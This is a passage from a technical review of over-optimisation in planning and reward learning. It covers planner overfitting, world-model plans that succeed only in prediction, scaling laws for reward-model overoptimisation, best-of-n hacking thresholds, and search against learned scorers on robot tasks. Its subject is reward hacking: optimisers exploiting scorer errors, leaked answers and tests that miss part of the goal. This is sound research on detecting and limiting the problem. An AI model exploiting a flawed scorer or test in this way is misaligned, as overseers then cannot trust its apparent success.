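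The safe horizon offers little protection against such a change. For a planner rewarded only when the task succeeds, there is a simpler guarantee than H. If two executors differ by at most δ in their response to any instruction, their success rates with the same planner over n instructions differ by at most nδ. To rule out reversals larger than 10 percentage points over 30 instructions, δ would have to be at most about 0.3%. Two different language models are unlikely to respond so similarly to every instruction, so the guarantee probably wouldn't apply, although that doesn't mean a reversal will happen.

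The theorems also assume that the planner sees the full situation, which may not hold if it sees only a screenshot. They further assume that the planner's policy set contains an open set, which may not hold for a language model because its weights limit which combinations of probabilities it can produce.

### Planner overfitting

The idea that a long planning horizon makes an inaccurate model more harmful predates the theorem about safe horizons. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) generated 1,000 random decision problems, each with ten states and two actions, and estimated the transitions and rewards from 5 to 50 short trajectories. The true discount factor was 0.99, but planning with a lower one usually gave better results in the real problem. The best discount factor rose with the amount of data.

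Jiang and colleagues explain this as overfitting. A planner with γ = 0 simply takes the action with the largest immediate reward, so only one policy can come out on top, barring ties. As γ rises, more policies become optimal under some possible set of transitions, until nearly all of them can be. Choosing among so many policies with a poorly estimated model is like fitting a very flexible curve to a few noisy points. With m states, k actions and n samples of each action in each state, they prove that the loss from planning is, with probability at least 1 − η, no more than

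(γ_true − γ)R / [(1 − γ_true)(1 − γ)] + 2R/(1 − γ)² × √[log(2mkN/η) / 2n]

Here R is the largest possible reward and N is the number of policies that could be optimal at discount factor γ. The first term is the loss from planning less far ahead than the task requires, and it falls as γ rises. The second is the loss from planning with an estimated model, and it rises with γ and falls with more data.

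Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extend the argument to any restriction on policies. A smaller set of policies may exclude the best one, but it also leaves fewer opportunities to exploit the model's errors. One of their restrictions is to plan as if some actions will be random, which makes it harder to tailor a policy to the model. Another is to use a smaller network. They trained a model of Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, on 40,000 recorded episodes, and then trained policies inside the model. Larger policy networks kept doing better in the model, but beyond about 250 hidden units they did worse in the actual game.

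However, shortening the horizon can also lower success. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) tested robot planners that looked five steps ahead. Even when they replaced the learned model with the real simulator, which makes no errors, success fell from 92% to 41% as the target moved from 5 to 20 steps away. With the learned model, planning as far as a distant goal raised success from 23% to 47%, even though prediction errors had more steps to accumulate. The right horizon therefore depends on the distance to the goal as well as the accuracy of the model.

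### Plans that succeed only in the learned model

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how often a longer search replaces a good plan with a bad one. Their planners use a world model to predict the outcomes of action sequences, and search for the sequence whose predicted outcome is closest to an image of the goal. The cross-entropy method, a common search procedure, samples 300 sequences in each of 30 rounds, keeps the 30 with the best predicted outcomes, and samples similar sequences in the next round. Tian and colleagues call the resulting plan adversarial if the world model predicts that it reaches the goal but it doesn't when executed.

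Each planner was tested by executing its current plan after every round of search, always from the same starting point. Some problems are solved by the plan from at least one round, and the adversarial rate is the share of these that the final plan fails. In the Wall task, an agent has to pass through a door to reach its goal. With the DINO-WM world model, success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted outcomes kept improving. Over 30 rounds, the search found plans that solved 122 of the 148 problems, but the final plan failed 64 of those, an adversarial rate of 52%.

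Across 13 combinations of world model, task and search method, the rate ranged from 0% to 68%. It was at least 14% in seven combinations and at most 8% in the other six. These rates overstate the net damage, because a search can lose some problems while solving others. On a cube-moving task, the rate was 16%, but overall success fell only from a peak of 68% to 64%.

The world model's own predictions were little help in telling adversarial plans from successful ones. Tian and colleagues tested several scores by AUROC, the probability that a score correctly ranks a random pair of plans, one of each kind, where chance is 0.5. On Wall, the predicted distance to the goal had an AUROC of 0.51, and no score based on the predictions exceeded 0.63 on either task they examined.

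The Wall failures were traced to a mistake in the training data. The recorded images showed the agent moving two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions showed it moving one. The model learned both, and the search exploited the inconsistency with actions that were too large. Retraining on corrected positions raised success from 39% to 82% and cut the adversarial rate to 5%.

Tian and colleagues also found a repair that left the world model unchanged. They trained a small network to estimate, from two consecutive predicted states, the total action needed to get from one to the other. The search then penalised plans whose actions did not match this estimate. This raised success on Wall to 76% and on the cube task from 64% to 79%. On Wall, it did better than stopping the search at its best round (56%), keeping actions within the range seen in training (52%) or penalising disagreement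 among five models (61%). However, in one combination with an adversarial rate of only 6%, the repair lowered success from 67% to 52%.

### How often the ranking reverses

The theorems prove that reversals exist but not how often an optimiser finds one. Skalse and colleagues raise this objection themselves, calling hackability "far from a guarantee of hacking" and their definition arguably too strict. The definition counts a policy with a low proxy score and a high true value as evidence against a proxy, even if training would never produce that policy. In their example, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change. They suggest weighting each reversal by its probability of arising during optimisation, which would require evidence about particular systems.

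World models overrate bad plans much more often on some tasks than on others. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, took tasks with a known solution and checked whether the model rated that solution above every plan the search had considered. If it did, the search had missed a good plan; otherwise, the model had overrated a bad one. When a planner using DINO-WM had to push a block into position, 29 of its 34 failures were missed plans. On a set of robot-arm tasks, all 67 failures came from overrated plans. Quadrupling the search raised successes on the block task from 62 to 70 out of 96, but successes on the robot-arm tasks went from 45 to 43 out of 112.

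Jia and colleagues then made the model less accurate by storing its predictor's numbers with only 6 bits each. The share of failures on the block task that came from overrated plans rose from 22% to 80%. The task and the search method were the same, so the increase came from the model's lower accuracy.

A poor ranking doesn't always prevent a good result. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) found that, after a small search in a maze task, the final candidates included a successful plan in 90% of episodes, but the top-rated candidate succeeded in only 56%. A wider search still raised the success of a single plan from 16% to 65% on Wall, with a separately trained version of DINO-WM. In the maze, after the wider search, replanning from new observations raised success from 77% to 91%.

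These experiments correspond only loosely to a language-model planner with a frozen executor. A world model approximates the environment, while a frozen executor carries out the plan. If the developer deploys the training executor on the same kinds of task, the executor adds no error in reward or transitions, so a reversal would need another cause, such as a gap in the success check.

The theorems about changed rewards and transitions become relevant when the developer replaces the executor or its provider updates it. Measuring how much of a plan's benefit survives such a change requires experiments that swap executors. A developer can check for a reversal directly by running several saved versions of the planner with each executor and comparing the two rankings.

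## What harder search against a learned score does

The most detailed measurements of over-optimisation come from systems that use a learned scorer in place of the true reward. Researchers optimise the scorer's output, by search or by training, and then measure the true reward of the result. Because the optimiser never has access to the true reward, they can tell how much of the apparent gain is real. Human judgements of the true reward are expensive, and these experiments need many thousands of them, so most researchers use a larger model in place of people, or a simulator that computes the true reward exactly.

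### Scaling laws

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set the pattern for later work in 2022. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its output the gold score. They trained smaller scorers, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences between pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model's answers against each scorer, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one the scorer rates highest. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell as optimisation continued.

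Two formulas fitted these curves. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the starting model, and R the gain in gold score:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast the gold score rises early on, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the distance d grows very slowly with the number of answers. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score would peak at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers. The whole gain would be lost at d = 5, which takes about 200 billion. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed its prediction at n = 60,000.

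The quality of the scorer mattered more than the size of the optimised model. Scorers trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, whatever their size. Above that threshold, more data and larger scorers both gave better gold scores. A language model with 6 billion parameters improved its gold score less than one with 1.2 billion because it started higher, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

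Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to extremal Goodhart, because with independent, light-tailed noise the gold score would have kept rising. They also found that a KL penalty worked like early stopping, limiting how far the model moved without improving the gold score at a given distance. Limiting distance can still be useful. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, trained models to summarise text and found that a KL penalty kept training stable, but a bonus for varied output did not reliably prevent over-optimisation.

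The reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a model directly on preferences, with no separate scorer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), where GPT-4's preferences replaced the gold score, the formula had half the error of a quadratic fit. However, KL divergence is a poor unit for comparing methods, because reinforcement learning in the 2022 experiments reached a much higher KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain.

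Using a gold scorer in place of people is convenient, but its errors may resemble those of the scorers trained on its preference labels. The measurements also don't capture any difference between what the gold scorer rates highly and what people want.

### How much optimisation the data can support

The 2022 study varied the amount of training data but found no clean law for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. Let M be the number of comparisons, K the limit on KL divergence, σ the standard deviation of true reward among possible answers, and p the share of those answers that suit a given prompt. In their model, true rewards are independent and normally distributed, and the average gain cannot exceed

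σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The formula combines two limits. First, a model that starts out choosing answers without regard to reward, and moves at most K from there, can gain at most σ√(2K). Second, the data limit the gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the data contain no information about the rest. The best of m normal draws exceeds the average by about σ√(2 log m), so each extra comparison raises this limit by less. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. Aouad and colleagues also construct scorers whose gains grow at the same rate as the bound, up to a constant factor.

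They recommend a KL budget that grows like log(pM), because a smaller budget wastes data and a larger one risks over-optimisation. The formula levels off but never declines, so the decline that Gao and colleagues measured must come from how real scorers fail.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold scorer with 70 billion parameters and trained scorers with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. For each trained scorer, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. For the smallest, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M, but log M explained 99.0%, too close to √log M to tell apart. For the two larger scorers, √log M fitted better than log M when the preferences contained no noise. These tests only selected or reweighted existing answers, so they don't establish that the law holds when a model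 is trained against the scorer.

### How many candidates to compare

Best-of-n is simple enough to analyse exactly. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, replace each score with its percentile u among ordinary outputs. The highest of n scores has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so if outputs at percentile u have an average true reward r(u), best-of-n has an average true reward of

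f(n) = ∫₀¹ r(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du

The hacking threshold is the point beyond which more optimisation lowers true reward while the score keeps rising. Suppose a scorer ranks the bottom 95% of plans perfectly, so that a plan at percentile u (from 0 to 1) has true reward r(u) = u, but the top 5% are worthless plans that it overrates. If the planner picks the highest-scoring of n random plans, its expected true reward is f(n) = 0.95ⁿ⁺¹ × n/(n + 1). This is 0.45 for a single plan and peaks at 0.62 with four. It falls to 0.32 with 20, which is lower than for a single plan, and to 0.07 with 50.

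For best-of-n, if r(u) changes direction at most once, so does f. Khalaf and colleagues state in their Theorem 1 that f changes direction at most once for any bounded, non-negative true reward, which is too general. Suppose plans are worth 1 if they lie between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the learned score or above the 99.9th, and 0 otherwise. Then f(n) = 0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which rises from 0.40 at n = 1 to 0.61 at n = 3, drops to 0.05 at n = 50 and climbs to 0.99 at n = 5,000. HedgeTune, their method for finding the best n, needs a sample of outputs with known true rewards.

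Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound how far best-of-N can fall short of a good comparison policy. Up to constants, the shortfall is at most

R·C·log(R/ε)/N + √(N ε²)

Here R is the largest possible reward, C measures how rarely the starting model writes the good answers, and ε² is the scorer's mean squared error on the starting model's answers. The part that shrinks with N reflects the better chance that the candidates include a good answer, while the part that grows reflects the risk of choosing one that the scorer overrates. With ε = 0.02, the growing part is 0.2 at N = 100 and 1 at N = 2,500. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which this growth is unavoidable, up to logarithmic factors. They also give an alternative to best-of-N that limits a different measure of distance, the χ² divergence, and has a guarantee that does not weaken as N grows.

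Searching one step at a time gives a scorer's errors more chances to affect the result. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) analyses a search that keeps the highest-scoring continuation at each step. The search fails as soon as a dead end outscores every continuation that could still lead to a correct answer. A weak generator makes this more likely by producing more dead ends. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) treats best-of-n as the special case of stepwise search with a single step.

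### A robot planner with a learned scorer

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, carried these measurements over to planning. Their planner controls simulated robots by Model Predictive Path Integral control (MPPI), a search method that averages many candidate plans. It starts from a cloned policy, a network trained to imitate recorded behaviour. At each moment, the planner does the following:

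1. It takes the next 20 actions that the cloned policy would perform.
2. It adds random noise to them to make 256 candidate plans.
3. It simulates every candidate with the true physics, so any mistake in the rating comes from the scorer.
4. It adds up the scorer's ratings of the 20 steps to get each plan's score Ĵ.
5. It gives each plan a weight proportional to exp(Ĵ/λ), where λ is called the temperature.
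6. It averages the plans with these weights, performs the first action of the average, and starts again from the new position.

A lower temperature λ means harder search. A plan that scores one point more than another gets 1.4 times its weight in gentle search (λ = 3) and more than 10⁴³ times its weight in hard search (λ = 0.01). In hard search, the planner therefore in effect chooses the highest-scoring plan.

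The experiments used two simulated walking robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, and a robot arm with several jobs, such as opening a drawer or sliding a plate. The scorer was a small neural network trained on pairs of recorded clips labelled with which clip was better. For the walkers, Bakshi and Bose used 2,000 crowd-sourced labels, which agreed with the true ranking on 73% of pairs for HalfCheetah and 64% for Hopper. For the arm, a program supplied deliberately noisy labels, which were right on 86–88% of pairs. The two researchers also labelled some pairs themselves without knowing the true returns. On the first 300 drawer pairs, the labeller called 18% ties and agreed with the true ranking on 97.6% of the rest.

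The table gives the average true return, where true return is the total true reward over a run. For the learned scorers on the arm, it also gives successes in brackets. "No search" means averaging the noisy candidates with equal weights.

| Task and labels | Cloned policy | No search | Learned scorer, gentle search | Learned scorer, hard search | Perfect scorer, hard search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
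| HalfCheetah, crowd | 412 | 233 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper, crowd | 502 | 418 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Drawer, 500 synthetic | 898 | 852 | 707 (18/20) | 504 (11/20) | 1,090 |
| Drawer, 300 human | 898 | 852 | 851 (20/20) | 216 (0/20) | 1,090 |
| Plate, 500 synthetic | 1,111 | 1,051 | 950 (20/20) | 436 (15/20) | 1,139 |

The perfect scorer, which uses the true reward, separates losses caused by bad scoring from losses caused by searching. On HalfCheetah it did better with hard search than with gentle search (980 against 884), while the learned scorer did much worse. On Hopper even the perfect scorer dropped from 575 to 396, because the robot often fell over after the 20 steps the planner could consider, so over-optimisation explains only part of the loss there.

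The scorer trained on human labels produced the clearest failure. With hard search the drawer opened in none of 20 runs, although the cloned policy that supplied the starting plans opened it in 10 out of 10. In one recorded run, the hand pulled in front of the handle without touching it. With the 500 synthetic labels, the hand instead rose into a part of the workspace that the training data never covered. The scorer's estimate of the run went up with synthetic labels as the true return fell, but went down with human labels. Bakshi and Bose suggest that with human labels the planner kept choosing plans that scored well at first but no longer did a moment later.

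Search did help in some settings. When the arm had to open a window, hard search raised the return from 295 to between 375 and 392, whatever the number of labels. On the drawer, hard search was safe with a scorer trained on 2,000 synthetic labels, and the return was 948. On the plate task, hard search with the same number of labels still cut the return from 977 to 319. Human labels were less harmful on the plate task than on the drawer, and gave a return of 1,066, compared with 499 for synthetic labels on the same pairs.

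These experiments are small, with 10 or 20 runs per setting and only two human labellers. When a learned physics model replaced the exact simulator, hard search against the learned scorer still lowered the drawer's return from 842 to 650, while search with a perfect scorer reached 1,013.

### The limit on search strength

Bakshi and Bose's Lemma 1 limits how misleading a score can be. Take N candidate plans with true returns Jᵢ and scores Ĵᵢ, and write eᵢ = Ĵᵢ − Jᵢ for the scorer's error. Without search, every plan has probability 1/N. Search changes these probabilities to pᵢ, and wᵢ = N·pᵢ is the factor by which it raises or lowers each one. Three quantities matter:

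- The true gain Δ is the average true return under the new probabilities minus the average under equal ones. The scored gain Δ̂ is the same difference calculated from the scores.
- The distance moved, s, is the square root of the average of (wᵢ − 1)². It is 0 without search and √(N − 1) if all the probability goes to one plan.
- The error spread, σₑ, is the standard deviation of the errors across the candidates. An error that all the plans share changes nothing, because it does not affect their order.

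The difference between the gains is the average error under the new probabilities minus the average error under equal ones:

Δ̂ − Δ = (1/N) Σ (wᵢ − 1) eᵢ

The factors wᵢ − 1 add up to zero, so subtracting the mean error ē from every eᵢ leaves the sum unchanged. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits an average of products by the sizes of the two factors, then gives

|Δ̂ − Δ| ≤ √[(1/N) Σ (wᵢ − 1)²] × √[(1/N) Σ (eᵢ − ē)²] = s·σₑ

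The true gain and the scored gain therefore differ by at most the distance moved times the error spread. No smaller bound is possible without more information, because the difference equals this bound when the scorer overrates each plan in proportion to the extra weight that search gives it.

If a developer knows only that the error spread is at most σ, the largest gain that search can guarantee is Δ̂ − σs. Theorem 1 identifies the weights that maximise this guarantee. When σ is at least as large as the standard deviation of the scores, no search can guarantee a gain, and the planner should keep equal weights. Otherwise, the best weights are wᵢ = max(0, (Ĵᵢ − c)/λ), where c makes them average 1, and the temperature satisfies

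λs = σ

With weights of this form, λs is the extra scored gain from moving slightly further, and σ is the most that move can add to the scorer's overstatement. Lowering the temperature improves the guarantee until λs equals σ and weakens it afterwards, so the stopping rule is to stop lowering it at that point.

Suppose four plans score 0, 2, 4 and 6, with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2.24, and the error spread is 1.83. The stopping rule then gives λ = 2 and s = 0.91.

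| Plan | Score | Probability, hard search | Probability, stopping rule | Possible true return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0% | 0% | 1.05 |
| B | 2 | 0% | 8% | 3.05 |
| C | 4 | 0% | 33% | 5.05 |
| D | 6 | 100% | 58% | 2.84 |

Hard search chooses plan D, which has a scored gain of 3 and a distance of √3. This guarantees only that the true gain is at least 3 − 1.83 × 1.73 ≈ −0.16. The true returns in the last column have exactly the error spread used in this bound, and they make D slightly worse than the average plan. The stopping rule has a smaller scored gain of 2, but it guarantees a true gain of at least 2 − 1.83 × 0.91 ≈ 0.33. Its true gain with the returns in the table is 0.60.

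The risk grows with the number of candidates. Choosing the best of 256 plans moves a distance of about 16. If the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the top score is about 2.8 above average, so hard search guarantees a gain only if the error spread is below about 0.18, which corresponds to a correlation of at least 0.98 between score and true return among the candidates. The theorem guarantees a gain from some gentler search whenever that correlation is positive.

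A worst-case guarantee can be too cautious. Bakshi and Bose checked 2,042 situations in which they knew the true error spread, and the stopping rule never lost. Hard MPPI gained more on average in 10 of the 13 settings, but in its worst situation in each setting it lost between 1.6 and 8 standard deviations of plan return. A planner that chooses again at every step has many chances to meet such a situation. The guarantee covers only the choice among candidates at each step, not the loss when a good 20-step plan leads somewhere bad later.

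### Why held-out accuracy did not predict safety

Developers usually check a scorer on held-out data, labelled pairs not used in its training. The drawer scorer trained on human labels was right on 97% of such pairs, the highest accuracy in the study, but it gave the worst planning results. The drawer scorer trained on 500 synthetic labels was right on 88%, yet its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true returns among the planner's own candidates.

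Held-out pairs come from recorded behaviour, where one clip is often plainly better than the other, whereas the planner has to rank 256 slight variations on one plan. The correlation between the learned score and the true reward across these variations predicted how true return changed at the start of search to within 6% in 11 of 13 settings. It had no relation to the held-out checks. For the Hopper scorer, the correlation was 0.08 on its labelled data but 0.66 on the planner's candidates.

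Close comparisons also mattered for the human labels, which were accurate but left out the close pairs that the planner most needed. The labeller had called 55 of the 300 drawer pairs ties. When Bakshi and Bose put all 300 pairs in their true order, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs, and it did equally well when they removed 55 pairs at random. When they instead removed the 55 ties, it never opened the drawer, even though the remaining 245 pairs were all in their true order.

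### Remedies and their limits

The stopping rule needs the error spread, which a developer doesn't know. Bakshi and Bose estimate it from 100 pairs of the planner's own candidates. Someone ranks each pair, and c is the share of pairs that the scorer puts in the same order. For normally distributed returns, the correlation is then ρ = sin(π(c − ½)), and the error spread is the standard deviation of the scores times √(1 − ρ²). If the scorer puts 60 of the 100 pairs in the same order, ρ is 0.31 and the error spread is 95% of the standard deviation of the scores, so the planner searches only gently. If it puts 50 or fewer in the same order, the planner does not search.

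With rankings based on the true return, this calibration prevented every failure on the drawer and plate tasks, and was the safest remedy in the study. Average returns on the drawer task were 840 with synthetic labels and 852 with human labels, and the average on the plate task was 959. The cloned policy had higher returns in all three cases, so a developer would have done better not to search. Developers can use the method to tell when search is unwise, but it lowers the return somewhat where search helps, as on the window task.

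A real robot has no access to its true return, so a person would have to rank the pairs. When the author whose labels had trained the scorer ranked them, the drawer opened in 5 of 10 runs, compared with 10 of 10 when the other author did. A person and a scorer trained on that person's labels can make the same mistakes, which the calibration cannot detect. Both authors also called about 70% of the pairs ties, which left the easier pairs and made the scorer look better than it was. Correcting for the ties raised the result to 10 of 10 with rankings from the author who had labelled the training data.

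Another remedy is an ensemble, a group of scorers trained separately. Scoring each plan by the average of five scorers minus their standard deviation raised the return on the drawer from 504 to 801 with synthetic labels. With human labels, the drawer still opened in only 1 of 10 runs. Scorers trained on the same labels make many of the same errors, so their disagreement understated the error spread by a factor of up to 2.8. Varying the pretraining helps somewhat. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that ensembles whose members differ from pretraining onwards hold up better under optimisation than those whose members differ only in fine-tuning.

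Labels on the planner's own behaviour helped most. Bakshi and Bose trained a scorer on 250 ordinary labels, ran the planner against it, and then labelled 250 clips of the planner's behaviour. Hard search then had a return of 834 on the drawer, compared with 504 when all 500 labels were ordinary. When they also used the cautious ensemble, the return was 975 and the drawer opened in all 10 runs. That was better than the cloned policy and matched the result with 2,000 ordinary labels.

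### When the score is actual success

A planner trained on a frozen executor's success differs from all of these systems because the executor attempts the task. If the success check runs tests, an unusual plan cannot earn a high score merely because it lies outside a scorer's training data. The values of α and β and the numbers of labels needed are specific to particular learned scorers, so they don't apply to this planner.

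*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) scored very short programs in two ways, by running them and by using a simple learned scorer. Choosing the best of 2,048 candidates by running them raised average correctness from 0.08 to 0.83. With the learned scorer, correctness peaked at around 512 candidates and then fell to 0.10. In a larger set of programs, the learned scorer's results levelled off instead of falling. Choosing by running the programs was guaranteed to succeed, however, because the same runs also defined correctness. The comparison is evidence about learned scorers, but it doesn't show what happens with tests that miss part of the goal.

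For imperfect tests, Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives an exact formula. Let a be the probability that a program is correct and passes, and s the probability that it passes at all. If a developer draws N programs and picks at random among those that pass, the probability of ending up with a correct one is

(a/s) × [1 − (1 − s)ᴺ]

Suppose 30% of programs are correct and always pass, and 10% of the wrong ones also pass. Then a = 0.30 and s = 0.37. The probability of success is 30% with one program and 73% with five, and it rises with each further attempt towards a limit of a/s, which is 81%.

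Further attempts can still do harm if a wrong program that passes the tests is worse than no program. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, let models retry short Python problems until a program passed the standard tests, then checked that program with a fuller set. When wrong programs that passed were penalised, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free. Models tend to pass the tests on easy problems early, so later attempts go mostly to hard problems, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong.

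The formula assumes that the programs come from the same source, but training changes the planner that shapes them. If plans that lead to false passes become more common during training, the ceiling a/s falls. Ranking plans by their pass rate over several runs also differs from picking at random among programs that pass. As the number of plans grows, the result depends on the quality of the plans with the very highest pass rates. If the success check is a judge model, the planner is again optimising against a learned scorer. Reddy M and Karmakar found that a weak judge became less reliable as the number of candidate programs grew, while a stronger judge remained significantly more reliable.

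Lemma 1 still applies in full because it does not depend on where the score comes from. The earlier invented plans A and B succeed 70% and 90% of the time with the training executor, but 68% and 35% with other executors. If true value means success with other executors, the errors are 0.02 and 0.55, with a spread of 0.265. Moving from an even mix to plan B alone is a distance of 1 and a scored gain of 0.10. The lemma's lower bound on the true gain is therefore 0.10 − 0.265 = −0.165, which equals the actual true gain. The error spread exceeds the standard deviation of the scores, 0.10, so by Theorem 1, no search is advisable.

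Calibration could also carry over to planners, though Bakshi and Bose tested it only on robots. A developer could take 100 pairs of plans from the trained planner, run them with a different executor, and count how often both executors do better with the same plan. The pairs would have to come from late in training, because agreement on the untrained planner's plans could miss the problem, just as held-out accuracy did with the drawer.

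## Credit the plan did not earn: luck, a capable executor and leaked answers

Rewarding a planner for actual success avoids a learned scorer's errors, but a plan can still get credit it did not earn. The executor may have passed by luck on a problem where the same plan usually fails. It may be able to solve the problem without any plan. Or the plan may contain the answer, so the executor only has to copy it.

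Luck, a capable executor and leaked answers each call for a different check. Suppose a plan for the meeting-room problem leads to five correct programs out of five. If that was luck, running the plan another 50 times will bring the pass rate down. If the executor can solve the problem by itself, the pass rate will stay high, but it will be just as high with no plan. Neither check detects a plan that contains the finished program, because the executor passes every time with the plan and may fail without it. To find the leak, a developer has to read the plan, or delete the program from it and run it again.

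### Luck and the optimiser's curse

Suppose a planner writes 16 plans that each truly succeed 60% of the time, and the executor tries each plan five times. The chance that a given plan passes all five trials is 0.6⁵, or about 7.8%. The chance that at least one of the 16 does so is

1 − (1 − 0.6⁵)¹⁶ ≈ 73%

The highest pass rate among the 16 plans will be about 94% on average, although no plan is better than any other.

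The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimiser's curse in 2006. It occurs even if every estimate is right on average. Write Ŝ for a measured pass rate and S for a true one, and compare the plan that scored highest with the plan that is truly best:

E[Ŝ of the top scorer] ≥ E[Ŝ of the best plan] = S of the best plan ≥ E[S of the top scorer]

The first step holds because no plan scored higher than the top scorer, and the last step holds because no plan has a higher true rate than the best one. So the top scorer's measured rate is too high on average, except in special cases where the two sides are equal. This is regressional Goodhart again, applied to a short list of plans.

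The usual correction is shrinkage, which moves each estimate towards a typical value. If earlier plans had pass rates of around 60%, a developer might add ten imaginary trials to each plan's record, six of them passes. A plan that passed 5 trials out of 5 then has an estimated pass rate of 11/15, or 73%. One that passed 27 out of 30 has 33/40, or 83%. The first plan has the higher raw pass rate, but the second has the higher corrected rate because its record is much longer.

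If every plan has the same number of trials, shrinkage gives a more realistic estimate for the top plan but does not change the ranking of the plans or GRPO training. With five trials each, shrinkage turns a pass rate x into (6 + 5x)/15, and neither the added constant nor the change of scale affects GRPO's advantages.

Luck does less systematic harm in training than in selection. Equally good plans are equally likely to get a lucky run, so the errors tend to cancel over many updates, though they slow learning. The winner's curse matters more when a developer keeps only the top scorer, for example when choosing one of several saved planners, or when the reward itself takes a maximum.

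*Beyond Repeated Sampling* (Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) compares two rewards of this kind. The planner, a 7-billion-parameter model, writes up to ten short hints for a hard maths problem, such as a suggestion to draw a tree diagram. A frozen 32-billion-parameter executor then makes 128 attempts at the problem, divided evenly among the hints, and the same model marks the answers against a key. One reward is 1 if any of the 128 attempts is correct. Hints that lead to success only once in 200 attempts would earn this reward 47% of the time. The other reward is the success rate of the best hint. It is less sensitive to a single lucky attempt but still overstates quality. If ten hints each had a true success rate of 10%, the best of them would score about 24% on average.

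Labiad and colleagues tested the planners on 1,000 new problems and counted how many the executor solved at least once in 128 attempts. It solved 19.0% with no hints, 28.9% with hints from the untrained planner, 35.3% with hints from the planner rewarded for any success, and 39.2% with hints from the planner rewarded for the best hint's success rate. Labiad and colleagues think the any-success reward did worse because it carries too little information, since all the sets of hints in a group often get the same reward. Bias doesn't explain the worse result, because the any-success reward is an unbiased estimate of the quantity being tested.

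The 19.0% is an example of the curse in reverse. Labiad and colleagues chose these problems because the executor had failed all 128 attempts at each one. When it made 128 fresh attempts, it solved almost a fifth of the problems with no help. Comparing the trained planner with the original score of zero would have overstated its gain as 39 percentage points instead of 20.

### What a plan adds

Let S₀ be the executor's success rate with no plan, so that uplift is the gain over S₀. If the plan corrects a fraction R of the executor's failures and spoils a fraction H of its successes, then

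uplift = (1 − S₀)R − S₀H

*Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues, 2026) uses this breakdown to assess a small model that writes hints for questions about photographs. Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of the models tested with the hints, answered 78.25% of the questions correctly without them. The hints corrected 49.4% of its errors, which raised its accuracy by 10.7 percentage points, and spoiled 6.0% of its correct answers, which lowered it by 4.7. A plan can gain less and lose more with a more capable executor, because more of the executor's answers are already correct.

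Comparing the planner with no plan can overstate its contribution, because any extra text may change what the executor tries. Labiad and colleagues tested this by giving their executor hints written for other problems. It solved 23.9% of problems with those hints, 19.0% with no hints and 39.2% with the right ones. About 5 of the 20 percentage points gained with the right hints therefore did not depend on the hints being relevant.

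### TraceLift

Han and colleagues use uplift to train a planner in a method they call TraceLift. The reward for a plan is

r = 0.5X + 0.5mU

Here X is 1 if the executor passes the success check on one attempt and 0 if it fails. U is the plan's uplift, estimated from three attempts with the plan and three without. The quality score m, between 0 and 1, comes from a learned scorer whose only inputs are the problem and the plan.

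Han and colleagues trained the scorer on 6,000 groups of reasoning examples, half about code and half about school maths. Each group contains a sound example and several copies with a deliberate flaw, such as a missing case or a wrong operation. On new maths groups, the scorer rated the sound version above a flawed one 99% of the time. Such accuracy doesn't guarantee that a scorer can rank a planner's own output, as the robot experiments with learned scorers showed.

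On average, the reward equals 0.5S₀ + 0.5(1 + m)U. The invented plans below are for a problem the executor solves 60% of the time without help.

| Plan | Success with the plan | Quality m | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, well reasoned | 80% | 0.9 | 0.49 |
| Helpful, badly reasoned | 80% | 0.3 | 0.43 |
| No effect, well reasoned | 60% | 0.9 | 0.30 |
| No effect, badly reasoned | 60% | 0.3 | 0.30 |
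| Harmful, badly reasoned | 40% | 0.3 | 0.17 |
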